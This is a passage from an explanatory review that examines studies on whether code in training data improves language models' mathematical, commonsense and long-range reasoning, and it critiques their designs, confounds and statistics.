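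Fan and colleagues also found that the correlation between code and commonsense reasoning differed by type of reasoning. In the larger models, scores on physical reasoning fell as the share of code rose. The correlation was −0.77 on PIQA, a test about everyday objects, and either −0.94 or −0.80 on HellaSwag, which asks how a described scene continues (the paper gives both figures). Scores on SIQA, a test of social reasoning, rose with the share of code, with a correlation of 0.51. The researchers suggest that code contains few descriptions of the physical world but may help with more abstract reasoning.

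The losses are better established than the gains. With only nine models, a correlation needs to be about 0.67 or stronger to pass the usual significance test, and the one for social reasoning is weaker than that. The rest of the training data also changed as the share of code rose from 25% to 45%, with general web text falling from 65% to 25% and curated material such as Wikipedia and scientific papers rising from 10% to 30%. A model trained on far fewer ordinary web pages might well get worse at everyday physical situations, whatever replaces them. Every mixture had at least 25% code, so the experiment can't show whether some code is better than none.

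Fu's hypothesis was about models that write out their own reasoning, and of these five experiments only DeepSeek's measured that.

| Experiment | Design | Model size | Model had to write its own reasoning? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Additive, with other differences between the models | 2.6B; also a 13B text-only model | No, the researchers supplied it | Small gains, probably a single question in logic; supplied reasoning helped both models about equally |
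| Shao and colleagues | Fixed budget for code against general text; additive against mathematics alone | 1.3B | Yes | Code before mathematics: 21.9% against 19.1% on GSM8K; code mixed with mathematics: 17.6%, below mathematics alone |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | Fixed budget | 470M and 2.8B | No | Reasoning best at 25% code, up 3.4% in relative terms; knowledge fell as code rose |
| Petty and colleagues | Both, with text-only controls of equal length | 374M | No | Gains on logical formulas and arithmetic; losses on some language and knowledge tasks |
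| Fan and colleagues | Code, web text and curated text all varied | 240M and 1B | No | At 1B, more code went with worse physical reasoning and perhaps better social reasoning |

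## Which features of code could carry over to reasoning

Source code has several features that might help a model reason: working program logic, a strict layout, names that refer back to earlier definitions, and often comments in English. The experiments that added code to training mostly didn't distinguish between them, and Aryabumi and colleagues even counted web-page markup as code. Later researchers have tried to separate these features.

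### Executable code on its own

*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* makes the strictest separation between code and explanation. The researchers sorted a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens into seven kinds of text. "Code" meant standalone functions and scripts without comments or explanations. Text that mixes code with explanation, such as notebooks and programmers' questions and answers, had its own category. They then trained one mixture-of-experts model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the pure code, keeping the mixed text and the number of training tokens the same for both.

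That number was probably far below 10 trillion. The appendix lists 24,000 training steps of 2,048 sequences each, or about 49 million sequences. These would have to average over 200,000 tokens each to cover the corpus once.

The model with code was much better at programming, but its mathematics scores were 14.38% lower on average, in relative terms. The loss was greater on harder problems. The model scored 0.4% higher on GSM8K, but 22.64% lower on MATH and 47.16% lower on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems.

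This doesn't show that code damages mathematical reasoning, because the comparison kept the training budget fixed and the researchers replaced the code with more of everything else, including mathematics and mixed text. If code made up 20% of the training tokens and mathematics 10%, removing the code would raise the share of mathematics to 12.5%. The model would then train on a quarter more mathematics and should get better at it. The researchers say that they measured substitution, and that using more of the budget for code leaves less for mathematics. An additive comparison, which adds code without reducing the other data, would show whether pure code does any harm.

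The loss on the hardest problems is also less certain than it appears from the headline figures. The researchers repeated the experiment with four other models, two mixture-of-experts and two dense. The table gives their scores in per cent, using a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| Model | MATH, with code | MATH, without | OlympiadBench, with code | OlympiadBench, without | GSM8K, with code | GSM8K, without |
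|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.40 | 33.60 | 10.22 | 9.33 | 54.59 | 56.48 |
| 16 experts | 24.00 | 27.00 | 14.22 | 10.81 | 46.40 | 49.73 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 38.00 | 45.40 | 15.56 | 12.91 | 64.59 | 63.08 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 22.80 | 25.60 | 4.15 | 0.59 | 26.99 | 29.57 |

As in the main experiment, the model without code does better on MATH in all four comparisons. But on OlympiadBench the model with code does better in all four, so the 47% loss in the main experiment becomes a gain. The paper nevertheless describes these results as consistent with the main ones. The appendix also gives the 16-expert and 32-expert models identical averages for four of the five groups of abilities, which looks like a copying mistake.

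The researchers also conclude that the reasoning gains others had credited to code are better explained by text that mixes code or mathematics with explanation. They may well be right, but they never removed the mixed text, so they didn't measure what it contributes. The distinction between pure code and mixed text matters for Fu's hypothesis because ordinary GitHub files contain comments, so the code OpenAI used in 2022 was probably less pure than the code in this experiment.

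### Structure without the program

If mixed text does help, the reason might be that it is organised into explicit steps that depend on one another. To test this, the same researchers looked for mathematics that resembled code. They filtered code-like passages out of web text, then trained a simple classifier to tell 200,000 samples of web text from 200,000 samples of code. They ran the classifier over their mathematical texts and kept those it scored as code-like.

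Their example is the problem of finding all whole numbers *n* for which *n*² + *n* + 1 divides *n*⁵ + *n*² + 1. The solution, written in numbered, indented steps, shows that *n*³ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*² + *n* + 1, so *n*² can replace *n*⁵. It then works with the simpler expression.

The researchers replaced part of the ordinary mathematics with texts of this kind and kept the total amount of mathematics the same. Mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average, again in relative terms. Scores rose by 23.17% on MATH and 47.78% on OlympiadBench, but fell by 6.29% on GSM8K. The researchers suggest that elaborate structure hinders a model on problems it can solve in plain prose. The drop is a problem for this explanation of GPT-3.5, since GSM8K was one of the main tests on which code-davinci-002 stood out.

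A check of a sample of the selected texts found no leftover code, so a model can apparently gain from code-like text that contains no code. It is less clear whether the structure produced the gain. The selected texts were about five times as long as the ordinary ones and averaged more steps (4.4 against 3.4). Indentation was common in them and almost absent elsewhere. Few people write mathematics in indented plain text, so the classifier may largely have found one type of source, perhaps the synthetic material the researchers had generated for the corpus. The researchers didn't compare the selected texts with equally long solutions in ordinary layout.

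Another, simpler explanation is that the models improved because they saw more chains of thought. Unlike a program, a worked solution with its intermediate results written out is already a chain of thought. If this is correct, code's only role was to train the classifier that found these solutions.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models first on abstract sequences with no subject matter, then on ordinary data. Simple algorithms generated the sequences, such as balanced brackets, lists to sort and lists with duplicates to delete. After training on 2.1 million abstract tokens, about 0.3% of the amount of ordinary text, a model needed only 55% as much web text to predict it as well as a model trained only on ordinary data. The corresponding figures were 67% for documented code and 86% for mathematics. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters still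 benefited.

In a separate experiment with very small models, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order of the symbols in the abstract sequences, and the benefit disappeared. This is the clearest evidence that a model can carry structure over from one kind of data to another, because the abstract sequences contain no facts or explanations that could account for the gain.

The experiment falls short of establishing Fu's claim. It mainly measured how well the models predicted text, and none of the follow-up tests measured written reasoning on problems like those in GSM8K. It shows that structure *can* transfer, but real code differs from strings of brackets, so it doesn't show that code helps in this way. The warm-up also improved models that later trained on code, so code was evidently not the quickest source of what the warm-up taught them.

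### Changing the code used for fine-tuning

Other researchers have compared types of code in fine-tuning, a short further round of training on an existing model. Their models had already seen a lot of code in pretraining, so these experiments can show which types of code are useful for fine-tuning but not where the models' reasoning originally came from.

*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* reports 3,331 experiments on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers built two sets of 120,000 examples, one of programming questions answered in code and one of ordinary instructions answered in prose. They compared untuned models with models tuned on code, on prose or on an equal mixture. A model tuned on code or on the mixture scored highest on 86% of the tests of mathematics and code understanding, and on 64% of the natural-language tests. The 64% is only 14 percentage points above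 chance, since two of the four options would come first half the time at random.

They then altered the code in two ways. Some changes damaged its meaning, for example by giving every variable a name like "var_4", replacing keywords with nonsense words or attaching comments from unrelated programs. Others changed its structure, for example by deleting all the spaces or rewriting the program as pseudocode, a flowchart or a numbered list of steps in English. Nearly all the changes lowered scores, though misleading comments did surprisingly little harm. The structural changes lowered scores more, especially in mathematics and programming.

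The researchers conclude that structure matters more than meaning, but their "structural" group combines changes that affect a program's organisation in opposite ways. Deleting the spaces obscures it, while pseudocode and flowcharts make it clearer. Outside code generation, pseudocode and flowcharts often did as well as the original code or better, so the drop in performance must have come mainly from the group's other changes. The numbered steps in English generally did worst.

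That can be reconciled with the gains from step-by-step mathematics because the two kinds of steps differ. A typical step in the rewritten programs is an instruction to put a dot before each consonant and convert it to lower case. Like a program, it doesn't include the result, so a model that trains on such lists gets no practice at working anything out. On this evidence, the useful part of code is its explicit algorithmic structure, which doesn't have to be in a real programming language.

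Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, looked instead at what the programs compute. They had an AI system sort 35,974 Python problems and solutions into ten categories, such as string parsing, sorting and dynamic programming (solving a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones). They then tuned six models on 1,706 examples from each category in turn, and on a balanced mixture of the same size.

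The mixture raised the average score on five question-answering tests by 0.6 to 2.9 points on all six models. The mathematics average rose on four models, though by only 0.1 points on one of them, and fell on the other two, including a 3.0-point drop on Gemma-2. All sixty single-category runs also raised the question-answering average. If any kind of program helps, the benefit probably doesn't come from the specific computation.

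It also isn't clear that code is what helps. Yu and colleagues compared the tuned models with the same models before tuning, but not with models tuned on an equal amount of prose. Much of the gain came from two science tests, ARC-Challenge and ScienceQA. The models wrote no reasoning on these tests, because the researchers only checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. In a check of one training run, the average over the other three tests rose in only 45 of 60 cases.

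Yu and colleagues also considered whether simple, practical programs teach a model to apply stated rules, since such programs often contain rules like charging a different price above ten items. They had an AI system label a sample of test questions as depending on rules or on facts. If the programs taught rule-following, their advantage over other code should have been larger on the rule questions, but on ARC-Challenge it was 0.28 points on those and 2.89 on the factual ones.

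For mathematics, the best category differed between models. On the medium-difficulty MATH problems, practical programs raised Llama 3.1's score by 7.6 points and dynamic programming lowered it by 2.9. For Llama 3.2, practical programs lowered the score by 1.9 points and dynamic programming raised it by 1.9. That test has only 105 questions, so a 1.9-point change is two questions, and some of these reversals may be noise.

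The limit on answer length also affected the results. In a follow-up with larger training sets, 16 of 30 tuned models scored higher on GSM8K than their untuned versions when answers were limited to 256 tokens, but only 6 did when the limit was 1,024. The untuned Qwen2.5 model scored 76.3% with the lower limit and 91.1% with the higher one. The tuned models wrote shorter answers on average, so some of their apparent gains in reasoning may have come from finishing within the limit.

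### Long-range dependencies

Fu's essay also suggests, more tentatively, that code training helps a model with long-range dependencies. In the version reposted as *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?*, Fu takes this idea from Peter Liu, a researcher at Google Brain. Liu's point was that the next word in ordinary language usually depends on nearby words, while code often needs longer dependencies to "close brackets or refer to distant defs", meaning definitions. Fu and colleagues thank Liu for comments made after the essay came out, so they probably added the claim later. A short Python program shows both cases:

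```python
tax_rate = 0.2
prices = [4, 10, 6]
# several hundred other lines
total = sum([p * (1 + tax_rate)
             for p in prices])
```

A model needs the definition in the first line to predict "tax_rate" in the fourth, and in a longer program that definition could be thousands of tokens back. It also has to track which brackets are still open to predict the last two characters, which close them in reverse order.

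Fu added that code might teach a model to represent hierarchy, because object-oriented programming uses inheritance. A programmer can define a general type, "Account", that has a balance, and then a "SavingsAccount" that builds on it. The second definition need not mention a balance, so a reader has to infer that a savings account has one because it is a kind of account.

These are reasonable intuitions, but prose has long dependencies too, as when a novel's last chapter depends on its first, and many dependencies in code are short, such as brackets that close on the same line. Fu and colleagues left testing the claim to future work. None of the studies discussed here tests it directly, and none examines inheritance at all.

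Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested a related skill in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*. The model reads the contents of seven boxes, then up to twelve changes, such as moving a map from Box 6 to Box 2, and has to state the final contents. Kim and Schuster had noticed earlier that GPT-3.5 models could do this and GPT-3 apparently couldn't, and they suspected that code training explained the difference, for much the same reasons as Fu. Programmers have to keep track of variables as their values change, so a model that learns to predict code might learn to keep track of things in general.

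Kim and colleagues compared three families of open models with versions that had further training on code. The code versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters did clearly better on boxes whose contents had changed, and so did DeepSeek's. The gains were small for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for Gemma. Further training on mathematics brought no consistent improvement, which is some evidence that the gains from code didn't come simply from more training. However, the models trained on the larger mathematical datasets had already been trained on code, and Kim and colleagues didn't have models trained on an equal amount of extra prose.

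The result supports the idea that code helps a model keep track of changing facts. It provides little evidence about distance, because the prompt is a few hundred words long and fits easily in the original GPT-3's context window.

Jiang and colleagues found some support for the idea about brackets. They trained small models on balanced brackets and then on a task in which the model sees 30 pairs of symbols and has to recall the partner of one of them. Accuracy rose from 10% to 98%. But these models had only two layers, and 30 pairs is again a very short text. Petty and colleagues found that adding more real code hardly changed how well their models closed brackets.

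In *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024) later continued training Llama 2 so that it could use documents of up to 128,000 tokens. They compared several mixtures of training data, including one with more code and another with more long documents from every source but each source's share unchanged (4.5% for code). The table shows how each mixture changed the model's prediction loss on text beyond the first 4,000 tokens, compared with the original mixture. Negative numbers are improvements, and the researchers treat changes larger than 0.01 as significant.

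| Type of text | More long documents from every source | More code |
|---|---|---|
| Code | +0.002 | −0.029 |
| Books | −0.014 | −0.010 |
| Scientific papers | −0.011 | −0.007 |
| Wikipedia | −0.044 | −0.042 |
| Web pages (C4) | −0.010 | −0.008 |
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | −0.010 | −0.002 |
| Stack Exchange | −0.006 | −0.003 |

Extra code made the model better at predicting long code. On every other type of long text, the balanced mixture did slightly better, though most of the differences are tiny. On short passages from books, extra code made predictions worse by 0.030. If code were especially useful for learning long-range dependencies, we would expect the mixture with more code to do better on long books, but it did not.

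All the mixtures contained some code, and Llama 2 had already seen code, so a model's first exposure to code could still matter. Prediction loss is also a poor guide to whether a model can find a fact in a long document. Fu and colleagues trained two models with nearly equal losses, and one was much better at retrieving a sentence hidden in a long text. They didn't report results on that retrieval test for the mixture with more code.

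They propose instead that a model mostly learns to use information from anywhere in a text during ordinary pretraining, even on passages of only 4,000 tokens, and that a small amount of further training on long documents unlocks this ability. In their experiments, 500 million tokens of further training produced most of the effect, with no increase in the share of code.
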